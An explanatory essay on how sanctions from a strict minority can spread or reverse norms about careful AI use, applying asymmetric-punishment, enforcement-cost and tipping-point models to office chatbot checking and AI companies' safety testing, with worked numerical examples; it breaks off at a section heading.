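# Social sanctions and the spread or reversal of norms on safe AI deployment

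## Norms, sanctions and the AI conduct they apply to

A social norm is a group's shared standard of acceptable conduct, which lasts because members expect one another to follow it. A sanction is a penalty or public disapproval for breaking a norm, ranging from a critical remark to exclusion from the group. People now direct sanctions at conduct involving artificial intelligence (AI) that they consider reckless. Colleagues criticise one another for relying on chatbots, customers boycott AI companies, and employees of those companies resign in protest. Some of these people form a stricter minority that wants more restraint than the rest of the group. It is an open question whether sanctions from this minority can change what everyone else does, and when such a change weakens or reverses. Researchers developed most of the relevant theory to explain hygiene, violence and cooperation, so applying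 it to AI is an inference.

### What counts as a social norm

Andrighetto and Vriens (2022), in *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*, define social norms as informal, shared rules about what one ought to do, which people follow because of social expectations and possible sanctions. In their account, which comes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whether people comply depends on whether they believe that enough others in their community conform, and that enough others think they ought to conform and may punish them if they don't. This distinguishes a norm from a habit such as brushing one's teeth, which people keep up whatever others do.

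Psychologists call a belief about what most others do a descriptive norm, and a belief about what most others approve of an injunctive norm. Gelfand, Gavrilets and Nunn (2024), in *Norm Dynamics*, count both as social norms, while Andrighetto and Vriens reserve the term for standards about what people ought to do. A workplace scenario from the survey experiment *Would I regret being different?* (2025) illustrates a purely descriptive norm. An employee who is unsure how to tackle a project can ask either an AI tool or a senior analyst. In some versions the employee has noticed that colleagues usually ask the AI tool, and in others that they usually ask the analyst. Knowing what is common in the office doesn't tell the employee whether anyone would object to the other choice.

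Laws differ from social norms in that officials write them down and a state enforces them. The boundary depends partly on terminology. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) treats laws as a subtype of "explicit" norm, one that people can state as a rule. The distinction is useful here because a legislature can repeal a law by a vote, whereas nobody has a simple way to change a social norm on purpose, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) takes from the philosopher Ryan Muldoon.

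Private attitudes can also differ from perceived norms. The same encyclopedia entry describes a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Psychologists call this shared misjudgement pluralistic ignorance. A survey of AI users' or developers' private views would therefore not reveal which norm they believe applies to them.

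### Sanctions, and the rules about using them

Research on everyday life mostly deals with three sanctions: confrontation, gossip and exclusion. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2021) explains how their effects differ. Confrontation makes the reason for the sanction clear to the offender. Gossip is less likely to start a fight, though it damages the offender's reputation and reminds the group of the norm. Exclusion can directly deprive the offender of opportunities. People choose between sanctions partly by the likely consequences for themselves. In one study that Gelfand and colleagues review, people confronted offenders when they had more power or had suffered the offence personally, and gossiped when they expected retaliation to be severe. Retaliation by the offender or the offender's allies is called counter-punishment.

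Boycotts, resignations and published ratings extend these forms to companies. A boycott is exclusion by customers. An employee who resigns and explains why is confronting the employer in public, and gives up a salary to do it. A published safety rating resembles gossip, though its source is named, because it passes an evaluation of a company to others who may deal with it. The analogy is loose, because the psychological studies are about individuals who offend other individuals. Still, informal penalties can have a strong effect even where formal ones exist. According to a review by Douglas, Holley and colleagues (2024), *Social sanctions in response to injunctive norm violations*, professional athletes report that bad press and hostility from other athletes deter blood doping more than the legal consequences do.

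Groups also have norms about sanctioning itself, called metanorms, which govern who may punish whom, how, and whether failing to punish is also an offence. Among the Turkana of Kenya, where peers punish men who shirk in warfare, interviewees wanted to punish people who failed to sanction shirkers and people who sanctioned them alone, without consulting others (described by Gelfand and colleagues). Metanorms vary between countries. Eriksson and colleagues asked 22,863 people in 57 countries to rate responses to ten scenarios, such as listening to music on headphones at a funeral. In countries where people thought physical confrontation and exclusion less appropriate, they thought gossip more appropriate. The country comparisons are rough because they rely on convenience samples of students and others.

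In much of the West, people usually do nothing when someone violates a norm. Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, asked 314 adults in Quebec how they would respond to a series of everyday violations. They chose inaction 73% of the time, gossip 12%, confrontation 10% and exclusion 5%. A person who does speak up can also break a metanorm. Douglas and colleagues note that an aggressive rebuke for a trivial offence may itself breach the norm of politeness, and bystanders then see the critic as the offender.

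### What bystanders learn

Bystanders who see a public sanction infer what the group approves of. Douglas and colleagues report that when bystanders see nobody react to a violation, they take the norm to be weaker.

Bystanders draw different conclusions from a punishment depending on who imposes it and why. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) tested this in *What people learn from punishment*, using invented societies so that participants had no prior opinion to rely on. In the scenarios, an authority catches someone doing an unfamiliar act, such as "daxing", and responds with a harsh penalty, a mild one or none. In the first study, 358 participants judged an act more wrong if the authority punished it. The effect was large when the scenario described the authority as caring about justice, and much smaller when it described the authority as not particularly concerned with justice.

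Their explanation is a model in which the observer reasons backwards from the punisher's choice. The observer assumes that the punisher scores each possible response as

*a* × (gain or loss to the punisher) + *b* × (effect on the target) + *c* × (fit between penalty and wrong)

and tends to choose the response with the highest score. The weight *a* stands for selfishness, *b* for bias towards or against the target, and *c* for concern with justice. The observer knows neither the weights nor how wrong the act was, and revises all four guesses together. If the punisher seems fair, a harsh penalty is best explained by a serious wrong. If the observer is already sure that the act was harmless, the same penalty is better explained by bias, and participants did judge punishers of harmless acts to be biased and less just. Applied to AI, this would mean that a public condemnation of some release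 can teach the undecided that the release was wrong, while convincing people who thought it harmless that the critics have an axe to grind.

The punisher's own stake also matters. In *The source of punishment matters*, Chen, Zeng and Ma (2020) told 122 students about a player who had kept 80 of 100 points and given away 20. All the students read the same rebuke, attributed either to the player who had received the 20 points or to an uninvolved third party. Students who thought a third party had written it guessed that others would give more on average (29 points vs. 26) and would approve of a larger amount (32 vs. 28). They also gave more themselves (37 vs. 31). A second experiment, with fines instead of words, found the same pattern. Neither experiment had a group that saw no punishment, so they don't show how much punishment achieves compared with none. By extension, criticism of an AI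 company from someone with nothing to gain should carry more information about the norm than the same criticism from a competitor.

### Strictness, enforcement and compliance

When people say a norm is "getting stronger", they may mean that it demands more restraint (strictness), that people punish breaches more often or more harshly (enforcement), or that more people do what it requires (compliance). *Rethinking Norm Psychology* similarly divides normative behaviour into compliance, enforcement and "commentary", meaning what people say one ought to do. Commentary is the usual evidence for strictness.

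A norm's strictness and its enforcement can change separately. In the Quebec experiment, participants saw how other people had responded to a new set of violations, mostly with punishment, and then returned to the original scenarios. They chose to punish more often than before, but their ratings of how inappropriate the acts were did not change overall. The ratings did rise for scenarios where a participant had switched from inaction to punishment. The choices were hypothetical, and 93% of the sample were women.

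Andrighetto, Szekely and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, found a divergence in the other direction. They compared surveys from 2019 and from March to July 2020, with 30,431 respondents in 43 countries. In the later surveys, people named more situations in which one should wash one's hands, but the reported frequency of punishing norm-breakers fell slightly. Tightness, meaning the overall strength of a group's norms and how little deviation it tolerates, also fell slightly. However, the punishment question was about norm-breakers in general, so the survey does not establish that people enforced handwashing less.

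People can evade a norm they still recognise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an ethnography of the Ik, hunter-gatherers who kept their norm of sharing but, when starving, hunted alone so that no one could expect a share of the catch. Something similar may happen with AI. Respondents in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) said that whether they disclose their AI use depends on the audience and the stakes, and one who was not ashamed of the work still mentioned "a stigma". If visible AI use falls after a round of criticism, people may therefore be using AI less or hiding it more.

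Scholars disagree about whether enforcement belongs in the definition of a norm. Douglas and colleagues hold that a standard is not an injunctive norm if nobody punishes people for breaking it. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* leaves punishment out of its measure of norm strength, which multiplies three quantities: how far group members' expectations agree, how well those expectations predict what others do and believe, and how narrow a range of conduct they allow. Because the quantities are multiplied, a group in total disagreement has no norm by this measure, however precise each member's view. The index does not measure how strict a norm is, so a lax norm can score as high as a strict one. The disagreement over enforcement is smaller than it looks if the *expectation* of punishment is what sustains a norm, since people may go on expecting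 a penalty for some time after others have stopped imposing it.

The distinction between a norm and compliance with it matters most for claims that a norm has reversed. A norm reverses when conduct that people had come to condemn becomes acceptable again. If more people break a norm but people still condemn the conduct, only compliance has fallen, and the norm may recover.

### Two arenas

Suppose an analyst at a consulting firm has a chatbot draft a client's market report and sends it on without checking the figures, some of which the chatbot made up. The analyst saves an afternoon. The client may invest on false numbers, and a colleague may have to rebuild the report or answer for it. Now suppose an AI company releases a powerful new model and publishes no safety tests. The company gains weeks on its rivals. If the model turns out to help with fraud or cyberattacks, many of the victims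 will be people who never used it, and outsiders cannot tell beforehand whether the company tested the model privately or skipped the tests. (Some companies have published policies on such testing, known as frontier safety frameworks.)

Economists call a cost that falls on others without compensation an externality. The sociologist James Coleman argued that norms emerge where externalities exist, because sanctions make the person who causes the cost bear some of it. Both cases broadly fit this argument, although the analyst may lose the client and the company may face lawsuits, so neither passes on the whole risk. Coleman's argument also gives a reason for a norm to emerge but doesn't guarantee that one will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many norms are harmful or inefficient, and that corruption persists in societies it has brought close to collapse.

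Existing sanctions also do not necessarily target the careless part of the conduct. In the experiment in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), people gave up their own money to punish peers for using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and punished heavier use more. People who only reported low use were punished more than people whose low use others could observe. Penalizing any use does little to encourage checking. It gives the analyst in the example a reason to hide their chatbot use, and hidden use is harder for a colleague to correct.

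A theory about what individuals expect of fellow group members fits an office better than it fits the companies that build the most capable models. An office has many people of roughly equal standing who see one another's work. Only a handful of companies build these models, and much of the pressure on them comes from staff, customers and governments rather than from their peers.

### Baronchelli on the speed of AI

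The conduct is new in both arenas. Baronchelli (2024), in *Shaping new norms for AI*, argues that AI changes much faster than norms usually form, and considers three ways they might form anyway. Baronchelli uses "norm" to include regulation, and concedes that this is an approximation.

Formal authority is the first route, but it requires legislators to guess what the technology will do. Baronchelli cites as a warning Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required a man to carry a red flag 60 yards ahead. It stayed in force for 31 years. AI is also easy to copy and to run without leaving traces, so rules are easier to enforce on official users in hospitals or schools than on criminals. The companies with the most expertise, meanwhile, have a stake in the outcome. In May 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT,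 called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems, and two days later threatened to leave Europe if the European Union regulated too much.

Informal institutions such as journals and universities can act sooner, and they have to, because students use a tool on the day it comes out. Baronchelli objects that they write rules for current technology and then copy one another, so the standard for a whole sector may come from whichever institution moved first or has the most prestige. A student can face contradictory rules during one degree. Compliance is also hard to check, since a journal that requires authors to declare AI-written text mostly has to trust them to do so.

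The remaining route is bottom-up emergence, in which people who are only trying to coordinate with those around them end up with a common standard. Models, laboratory experiments and data on language change suggest that several alternatives first compete, possibly for a long time, until a chance fluctuation puts one ahead and nearly everyone quickly adopts it, even though it need not be the best option. A committed minority can later overturn that norm by growing past a tipping point, the share of a group beyond which a new norm spreads to nearly everyone without further pushing. Sanctions give such a minority another way to change the norm, particularly under asymmetric punishment, where people who prefer a strict norm punish lax conduct more than people who prefer a lax norm punish strict conduct. Baronchelli adds that AI bots posting online could enlarge a minority enough to reach the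 tipping point.

The essay is an opinion piece from the first year of ChatGPT, and it does not measure how long norms take to form. Some norms form quickly: the handwashing standards in the 43-country survey shifted within months, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that strangers can settle on new norms in a short time. Baronchelli's argument is stronger when applied to activities that change while norms are forming. Handwashing stayed the same activity while people learned to do it more, but a rule about how closely to check a chatbot's work can suit one model and be too lax or too strict for the next before most offices have agreed on it.

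## How a strict minority's punishment can shift a norm

Over several centuries, people in many societies have grown stricter about violence, spitting and other contact with bodily fluids, a change the sociologist Norbert Elias called the civilizing process. Scholars have credited technology, rising prosperity and tougher laws, but these do not explain well why such different societies moved in the same direction. In *Asymmetries in punishment propensity may drive the civilizing process*, Strimling, Eriksson and de Barra (2018) looked for the cause in how people punish one another in everyday encounters. Researchers had mostly thought of such informal punishment as a way of maintaining norms, but the new idea, Eriksson told Stockholm University, was that it can also change them.

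### The theory of asymmetric punishment

In any group, some people prefer a stricter norm than others do. Washing your hands after every handshake may look fussy but endangers nobody, whereas never washing them may spread infection. Strimling and colleagues therefore expect strict people to feel more threatened by lax conduct than lax people feel by strict conduct. People who feel threatened are more likely to punish, if only with a frown, so lax people face more punishment and tend to become stricter to avoid it. Over many encounters, the group's conduct moves towards the stricter norm without planning or persuasion, even if only a small part of the group preferred it at the start.

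The paper demonstrates this logic with a formal model and tests some of the model's assumptions with survey experiments. Its abstract and public summaries describe the model without the equations. The model assumes that people prefer different norms and that those who prefer the stricter one are more inclined to punish. Under these assumptions, norms can gradually become stricter. The Institute for Futures Studies' *The road to civilization goes through threat and punishment*, a press release about the paper, adds that those who are punished tend to adapt "no matter how common the stricter norm is" among everyone else. Whether that holds depends on how people respond to punishment, which the worked example below examines. Such a model can show that asymmetric punishment could tighten norms, but not that it did so historically.

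Under this theory, norms can loosen as well as tighten, depending on which conduct people find threatening. Crying in public has become more acceptable in nearly all countries that Strimling's team later surveyed, according to the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *Predicting future social norms*. Strimling and Eriksson (2019) set out a broader framework, "emotional selection", in which a custom can spread by being more appealing, more memorable or less offensive than its rivals. Strict hygiene, for example, would spread because it offends fewer people.

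When both sides push equally hard, the larger one usually wins. Helbing, Yu and colleagues (2014), in *Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences*, simulated two groups that prefer opposite behaviours. Each person gains 1 from matching the person they meet and 0.5 from doing what they prefer. In one simulation, 80% of people belonged to the majority, half of each group began by following its own preference, and the majority's behaviour became the norm. The minority's behaviour won when 90% of the minority but only 25% of the majority began by following their own preference. About 78% of the whole population was then already behaving as the minority wished at the start (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.75). A minority that punishes more than the majority does could succeed without that head start.

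### A worked example

The following figures are invented, and the arithmetic is an illustration of the theory rather than the published model. Suppose that 20% of the people in an office prefer care, meaning that one should check a chatbot's output before passing it on. The other 80% would rather not bother. One randomly chosen colleague sees each piece of work. Colleagues who prefer care punish unchecked work half the time, for example by complaining about it. The rest punish careful work 5% of the time, perhaps by teasing the person who spent an hour on it. The chance of punishment is then:

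- for lax conduct, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10
- for careful conduct, 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04

Switching from lax to careful conduct lowers the chance of punishment by 0.06. Someone who considers only their own costs will switch if 0.06 times the harm of one punishment exceeds the cost of care.

The general condition is easier to see in symbols. Let *s* be the share of people who prefer care, *p* the chance that they punish lax conduct, and *q* the chance that everyone else punishes careful conduct. Let *h* be the harm of one punishment and *c* the cost of care. Care pays if

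*s* × *p* − (1 − *s*) × *q* > *c* / *h*

If care is free, the right-hand side is zero and the two pressures balance when *s* = *q* / (*p* + *q*). Here that is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. A strict minority of just over 9% can outweigh a majority of nearly 91% because its members punish ten times as often. In general, if the majority is *n* times as large as the minority, the minority has to punish more than *n* times as often. A minority of 20% has to punish more than four times as often as the rest, and a minority of 5% more than nineteen times as often.

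A strict minority can therefore punish more readily than the majority and still fail to shift the norm. Suppose the majority punishes careful conduct 20% of the time instead of 5%. The minority still punishes lax conduct 50% of the time, but a careful person now faces a 0.16 chance of punishment (0.8 × 0.2) and a lax person only 0.10 (0.2 × 0.5), so punishment favours laxness. The minority share at which the two risks are equal rises to 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29%.

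A positive cost of care also raises the break-even share, to (*q* + *c* / *h*) / (*p* + *q*). At the original rates of punishment, the minority has to reach about 27% if that cost is a tenth of the harm from one punishment. If the cost is more than half the harm, being careful is worse for a person than being lax even when everyone in the office prefers care, because a lax person escapes punishment half the time.

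Suppose a complaint is as unpleasant as losing an hour. The reduced chance of a complaint is then worth 3.6 minutes of checking with one onlooker, and 36 minutes with ten who react independently. That is still far less than the afternoon that the analyst in the earlier example saved by not checking. Frowns and remarks can be enough to motivate quick precautions, but making someone give up an afternoon requires a more serious penalty, such as a lost client or a bad reference.

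The example also assumes fixed rates of punishment, and its rate for the strict minority, half the time, is high. Participants in the Quebec experiment chose some form of punishment for only 27% of everyday violations. If the strict minority punished at that rate, a lax person's chance of punishment would be 0.054, only slightly above the 0.04 for a careful person, and the break-even minority would be about 16%. Strict people probably punish more than average, so 27% may be too low for them.

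People also look to others before they punish, as Désilets and colleagues observed in Quebec. *Conditional punishment* (Li, Molleman and van Dolder, 2020) found that people also punish more when most others follow the norm. A small strict minority may therefore punish less often. If strict people made up 10% of the office and punished only 25% of the time, lax conduct would have a 0.025 chance of being punished and careful conduct a 0.045 chance.

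### How people respond to punishment

So far, we have assumed that everyone in the office knows the odds of punishment and weighs them. Real people might instead change what they do when somebody complains. Suppose that one randomly chosen colleague observes each person in each round, and that every punishment makes the target switch conduct but not preference. In each round, 10% of lax people become careful and 4% of careful people become lax. The careful share stops changing when equal numbers switch in each direction, which happens at 71% of the office (0.10 / 0.14). This rule has no break-even point. A strict minority of 5% would still lead about a third of the office to act carefully.

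A punishment might also change what the target prefers, so that a new convert to care starts complaining about unchecked work. The share of people who prefer care then changes in each round by

*s* × (1 − *s*) × (*p* − *q*)

The product *s* × (1 − *s*) appears because a conversion in either direction requires a strict person and a lax person to meet. The change is positive whenever *p* is greater than *q*, however small the minority. With the original figures, the share preferring care grows from 20% to 78% in six rounds. This growth would take much longer if only one punishment in ten converted anybody, but the direction would be the same. The rule is consistent with the press release's phrase "no matter how common", although the release does not specify how the published model treats preferences.

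| How people respond | The 80% punish care 5% of the time | The 80% punish care 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| They weigh the chances of punishment, and care is free | Lax people have reason to become careful | Careful people have reason to become lax |
| They switch conduct after each punishment but keep their preference | 71% end up careful | 38% end up careful |
| They switch both conduct and preference | Care spreads to nearly everyone | Care still spreads to nearly everyone, more slowly |

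Whether people have changed their preferences or only their conduct matters most for whether the change lasts. If only their conduct has changed, the norm depends on the original minority. If those strict colleagues leave the office, the only punishment left is the occasional teasing of careful people, and people gradually return to their old conduct. Converts whose preferences have changed keep up the punishment themselves.

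People may also privately prefer the lax norm but follow the strict one and complain about anyone who doesn't. An employee who has given up an evening to check a report may well resent a colleague who skipped the check. In the simulations by Helbing and colleagues, pressing others to match one's own public behaviour established a shared norm more effectively than pressing them to match one's private preference. Such hypocrisy could make a norm more stable than one would expect from a survey of private preferences.

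### Whether the theory applies to AI

No published study appears to have tested the theory on conduct involving AI, so applying it there is an inference. When the paper came out, the Institute for Futures Studies left open whether the explanation would work for other kinds of norms. Eriksson and Strimling have since studied what the public finds acceptable in the use of AI, but that study did not measure punishment. Each of the theory's assumptions therefore has to be checked separately against the available evidence.

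People can only punish conduct that they notice or suspect. *Acculturation of hygiene norms among immigrants to Sweden* (Krueger, Eriksson and colleagues, 2023) offers some indirect evidence that this matters. The 447 immigrants in the study, who came from 12 countries, were stricter about handwashing and spitting than people in their home countries. The researchers had expected the immigrants' norms to fall between those of their home countries and those of Sweden, which are comparatively lax. They suggest that newcomers err towards strictness because they are unsure of the local norm and know that seeming dirty has worse consequences than seeming fussy. On toothbrushing, which other people rarely see, immigrants did not differ significantly from people in their home countries. But this contrast may be an artefact, because the toothbrushing question distinguished only a few levels of strictness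 and few people anywhere brush more than twice a day.

Chatbot use is closer to toothbrushing than to spitting because it is easy to hide. In the Harvard Gazette's *Do you have a guilty AI secret?* (2026), Newman, the director of art and education at Harvard's metaLAB, says that people don't know what the rules are. Newman invites passersby to put anonymous notes about their AI use in a wooden box, and one person admitted to using AI for official policy language "without necessarily disclosing" it. A newcomer who is unsure about spitting in the street can refrain or take the risk, but an employee who is unsure about AI can also use it quietly.

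The penalty for concealed use may be small. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, 491 British participants paid to destroy part of the bonus that another person had earned by counting emojis. They destroyed an average of 36% if they knew that the person had used a large language model on every task, about 10% if they knew that the person had not used one at all, and 11.5% if the person only claimed not to have used one. On these figures, a heavy user who lied about it would have avoided most of the roughly 26-point penalty for open use.

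In the worked example, suppose colleagues notice unchecked work only one time in four but always notice time spent checking. The chance of punishment for lax conduct falls from 0.10 to 0.025, below the 0.04 for careful conduct, so the pressure now favors lax conduct. Disapproval of secrecy could offset some of this effect, but the evidence is mixed. PsyPost describes a study in which participants rated open use of AI communication tools as more acceptable than secret use (3.41 versus 2.72 out of 5). In a second study, where participants did not see the two versions side by side, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

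AI companies release their models publicly, so anyone can see whether a company published safety tests with a new model, but it is much harder to tell whether the tests were any good. Critics can therefore punish a missing report more reliably than a careless one, and a company could satisfy many of them just by publishing a report.

**Threat.** Poor hygiene can immediately provoke disgust and fear of infection. A made-up figure in a market report looks like any other figure, and the harm may appear weeks later and fall on somebody else. People do see danger in some uses of AI when a survey describes them. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans about 100 uses and treatments of AI, with each participant rating 12 on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Letting AI determine criminal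 sentences without human review scored 1.85, and 91% of those who rated it called it risky. An organisation forcing an AI system beyond its safety parameters scored 1.61, and 93% called that risky. The second item mentioned possible damage to the system, so some participants may have been thinking of risk to the machine rather than the public.

Risk was only one reason for disapproval. Ratings of risk and benefit together accounted for 69.6% of the variation in how acceptable the 100 items were. Adding dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability raised this to 91.4%. A romantic relationship with an AI robot scored 1.89, about the same as automated sentencing, although only 42% called it risky (97% called it unnatural). If people punish what they find unacceptable, they may discourage strange uses of AI as strongly as dangerous ones. But people sacrifice nothing by giving a low rating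 on a survey, so the ratings don't show that anyone would confront a colleague or leave a company over the conduct.

The emoji experiment is a better test of willingness to punish, because participants paid to punish others. But they were probably not responding to danger, since everyone they could punish had solved every task correctly and using the model harmed nobody. Participants rated heavier users as lazier and less competent, which suggests that they objected to an unearned bonus rather than to carelessness.

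Lax people have more reason to punish care when it inconveniences them, and frequent handwashing barely affects bystanders. In the emoji experiment, participants did not punish restraint with AI either. They destroyed roughly 10% of the bonus of people who had declined to use the model, about the same as for people who never had access to it. But this may not hold for colleagues with a shared deadline, because the participants had no stake in how long anyone took over the counting. If checking holds colleagues up, they may well punish it 20% of the time rather than 5%, which is enough to reverse the pressure in the worked example.

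The same problem is probably worse inside an AI company. A delay of several weeks for further testing affects colleagues who have worked towards the release, customers who are waiting for it and investors who fear losing ground. Rival companies gain from the delay, so they have little reason to punish it. The theory should fit delays like this worst. It should fit best where a precaution puts little burden on other people, such as telling a client that a chatbot drafted a report, or perhaps publishing the results of tests that a company has already run.

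**Whether punishment leads to care.** The theory works only if people avoid punishment by becoming stricter. They may instead hide their conduct, argue back or seek out more tolerant company. *Can Asymmetric Punishment Explain Norm Changes?*, a Swiss experiment on handwashing, found that protests against complaints were nearly as intense as the complaints. The worked example assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet a strict colleague. If all the strict people worked in one department, they would not punish lax people in other departments, whatever the share of strict people in the firm. Critics of AI companies are often separated in this way from the people they criticize, since many work outside the industry and have no say over whom the companies hire or who buys from them. A valued engineer's resignation harms the company directly, but the company also loses someone who might have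 objected the next time.

If familiarity with AI reduces the sense of threat, the strict minority would shrink and become less ready to punish as AI spreads. In the American survey, Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI judged its uses somewhat more acceptable (a correlation of 0.22), and that people who had experience of a particular use tended to see less risk in it. In the emoji experiment, regular users of language models increased their punishment less steeply as the other person's use rose. Neither study followed people over time, so these patterns may arise because tolerant people take up AI rather than because using AI makes people tolerant. In the worked example, a fall in the minority from 20% to 8% would turn the pressure towards laxness (0.040 against 0.046), even if the remaining members punished as often as before.

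## Other models: tipping points, the cost of enforcement and hidden opinion

In the worked example, complaining about a colleague's unchecked report did the complainer no harm, but real critics can lose an ally or a promotion. Asymmetric punishment is also only one way for a minority to change a norm. Other models start from who bears the burden of enforcement, how many people have already switched, what people believe about one another, or who has the power to hurt whom. These models were not developed with AI in mind, so applying them to it is again an inference.

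### Who pays for enforcement

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod published a simulation of a group in which players lose points when they punish others. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt it from Axelrod's description. Each of 20 players gets chances to defect, which gains the defector 3 points and takes 1 point from every other player. Other players may notice the defection, and any who do can punish it. Each punishment takes 9 points from the defector and 2 from the punisher. Players differ in how much risk of being seen they accept and in how often they punish. After every four rounds, the highest scorers leave two copies of themselves and the lowest scorers leave none. The model is an example of evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of how strategies spread when people copy those who do well.

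In this game, a single player who always punishes can deter defection. A defector gains 3 points but loses 9 if punished, so defecting lowers a player's expected score when the punisher has more than a one in three chance of noticing. But the punisher loses 2 points each time, while everyone else benefits from the better behaviour without losing any. Players who behave well but don't punish therefore score higher than those who do both, and punishers become rarer until defecting raises a player's expected score. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed Axelrod's conclusion that the norm is collapsed most of the time.

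Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, under which players also punish anyone they catch ignoring a defection, with the same point losses for punisher and punished. He found that this could prevent defections if the group started out favourably enough. When Galan and Izquierdo ran the simulation for much longer with the same parameters, the metanorm failed most of the time, wherever the group had started. Small changes to the parameters could also reverse the original result. Punishing a bystander also takes 2 points from the punisher, so players are again tempted not to punish.

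Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe the general problem that people who punish defectors provide a public good, which cooperators who don't punish can exploit. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, offer a partial answer: punishing is a small burden once offences are rare. That helps to maintain an existing norm, but it doesn't help a strict minority at the start, when nearly everyone is an offender and the burden is greatest. Acting together can reduce the burden. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* reports on a later model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles in which group members punish collectively. By this reasoning, a statement signed by hundreds of AI developers should be easier to sustain than a series of lone resignations.

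Suppose that enforcement does take hold. In 1992 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed that it can then stabilise almost any conduct, whether or not the conduct does anyone any good. Noblit and Hadfield (2023), in *Normative Conflict and Normative Change*, give a version of the condition. In a group of *n* people who all punish deviation, a lone deviator gains only if

private saving from deviating > (*n* − 1) × (*p* + *k*)

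where *p* is the harm of being punished by one person and *k* is the cost of punishing that person back. The benefit of the norm to the group appears nowhere. If each such quarrel costs ten minutes, a norm in an office of 20 survives unless breaking it saves more than 190 minutes. It makes no difference whether the norm is to check a chatbot's figures, to fill in a pointless form, or never to hold up a colleague by checking anything.

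In Boyd and Richerson's model, as Noblit and Hadfield recount it, punishers cannot invade a population of defectors who ignore them until they make defectors who give in better off than those who don't. This supports the worked example's point that the outcome depends heavily on how people respond when somebody complains.

### Tipping points

Punishment is not the only reason to follow others. In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model, each person joins in once a certain share of the group has done so. Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez (2024), in *Modelling social norms*, write the rule as

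next share = fraction of people whose threshold is below the current share

In a hypothetical office of 100 people, 20 check chatbot output whatever others do, 15 will check it once 20 others do, and 65 will check it only once 50 others do. Checking spreads to 35 people and stops. If 15 of those 65 needed to see only 35 others checking, it would spread to everyone. The offices in these two cases would look almost identical in a survey of attitudes.

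Thresholds also make a norm hard to undo. In one example in the review, where thresholds cluster around an average, a behaviour that hardly anyone follows spreads only when that average falls below about 23%. Once nearly everyone follows it, it survives until the average rises above about 77%. A strict norm on AI could therefore survive a large drop in enthusiasm for it. If the norm did collapse, restoring the old level of enthusiasm would not bring it back.

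A committed minority, whose members never change their opinion, can push a group past a tipping point. In a 2011 model by Jierui Xie and colleagues, people hold one of two opinions, or both, and talk in random pairs. A listener who hears a new opinion adds it to the old one. If the listener already held it, both speaker and listener drop the other opinion. When committed people exceed about 10% of the population, everyone else converts quickly. Below that share, conversion in a large population takes so long that it practically never happens. The widely quoted 10% figure assumes that nobody is equally committed to the other side and that people lose nothing by changing their minds.

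Neither assumption suits a norm that costs people time. De, Nau and Gelfand (2017), in *Understanding Norm Change*, let each of two norms have its own payoff and add a "need for coordination", *c*, which runs from 0 to 1. A person who meets someone following the other norm loses the fraction *c* of their payoff. If the old norm pays *a* and the new one pays *b*, the old norm can hold out only if *c* is at least (*b* − *a*) / *b*. When it can, the new norm has to start above this share of the population:

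1 − [*b* − (1 − *c*) × *a*] / [*c* × (*a* + *b*)]

If the new norm's payoff is a quarter higher than the old one's, the critical mass is about 19% of the group when *c* is 0.3, 33% when *c* is 0.5, and 44% when *c* is 1. If *c* is below 0.2, the new norm needs no critical mass. If the new norm is instead the stricter one, and its payoff is a fifth lower because care takes time, the critical mass is 67% when *c* is 0.5. The tipping point therefore varies between settings, and it can be well above half for a norm with a lower payoff. Sanctions reduce the critical mass for a stricter norm by lowering the payoff of lax conduct.

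The need for coordination is one way to represent tightness. De, Nau and colleagues (2018), in *Tipping Points for Norm Change in Human Cultures*, represent it as pressure to conform. Each norm's appeal is a weighted average of its payoff and its popularity, with a weight *m* on popularity. In the simplest version popularity counts as 1 for the majority's norm and 0 for the minority's. If *x* is the share following the new norm and *d* its payoff advantage, the share grows at the rate

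*x* × (1 − *x*) × [(1 − *m*) × *d* ± *m*]

with a minus sign while the new norm is in the minority and a plus sign afterwards. Take a payoff advantage of 0.7, the value in the paper's own illustrations. When a tenth of the group has switched, a loose group with *m* at 0.1 changes about 26 times as fast as a tight one with *m* at 0.4. When 60% have switched, the tight group is about 12% faster. So a tight group barely moves for a long time and then moves all at once. If *m* is above 0.41 it never moves, although everyone would gain by switching.

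The same equation is less encouraging for a strict minority when taking care leaves the individual worse off. In that case *d* is negative, and both terms push against care while fewer than half practise it. But if a majority does come to practise it, enough pressure to conform will keep the practice in place despite the disadvantage to individuals. In a model of mask-wearing by Yang and colleagues, which the 2024 review describes, tightness similarly delayed masks at first, sped up their adoption after the tipping point, and kept people wearing them when the risk of infection had fallen. By analogy, a profession with strong norms, such as auditing, might take up rules on AI later than a start-up would and abandon them later too.

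### Two groups that want different things

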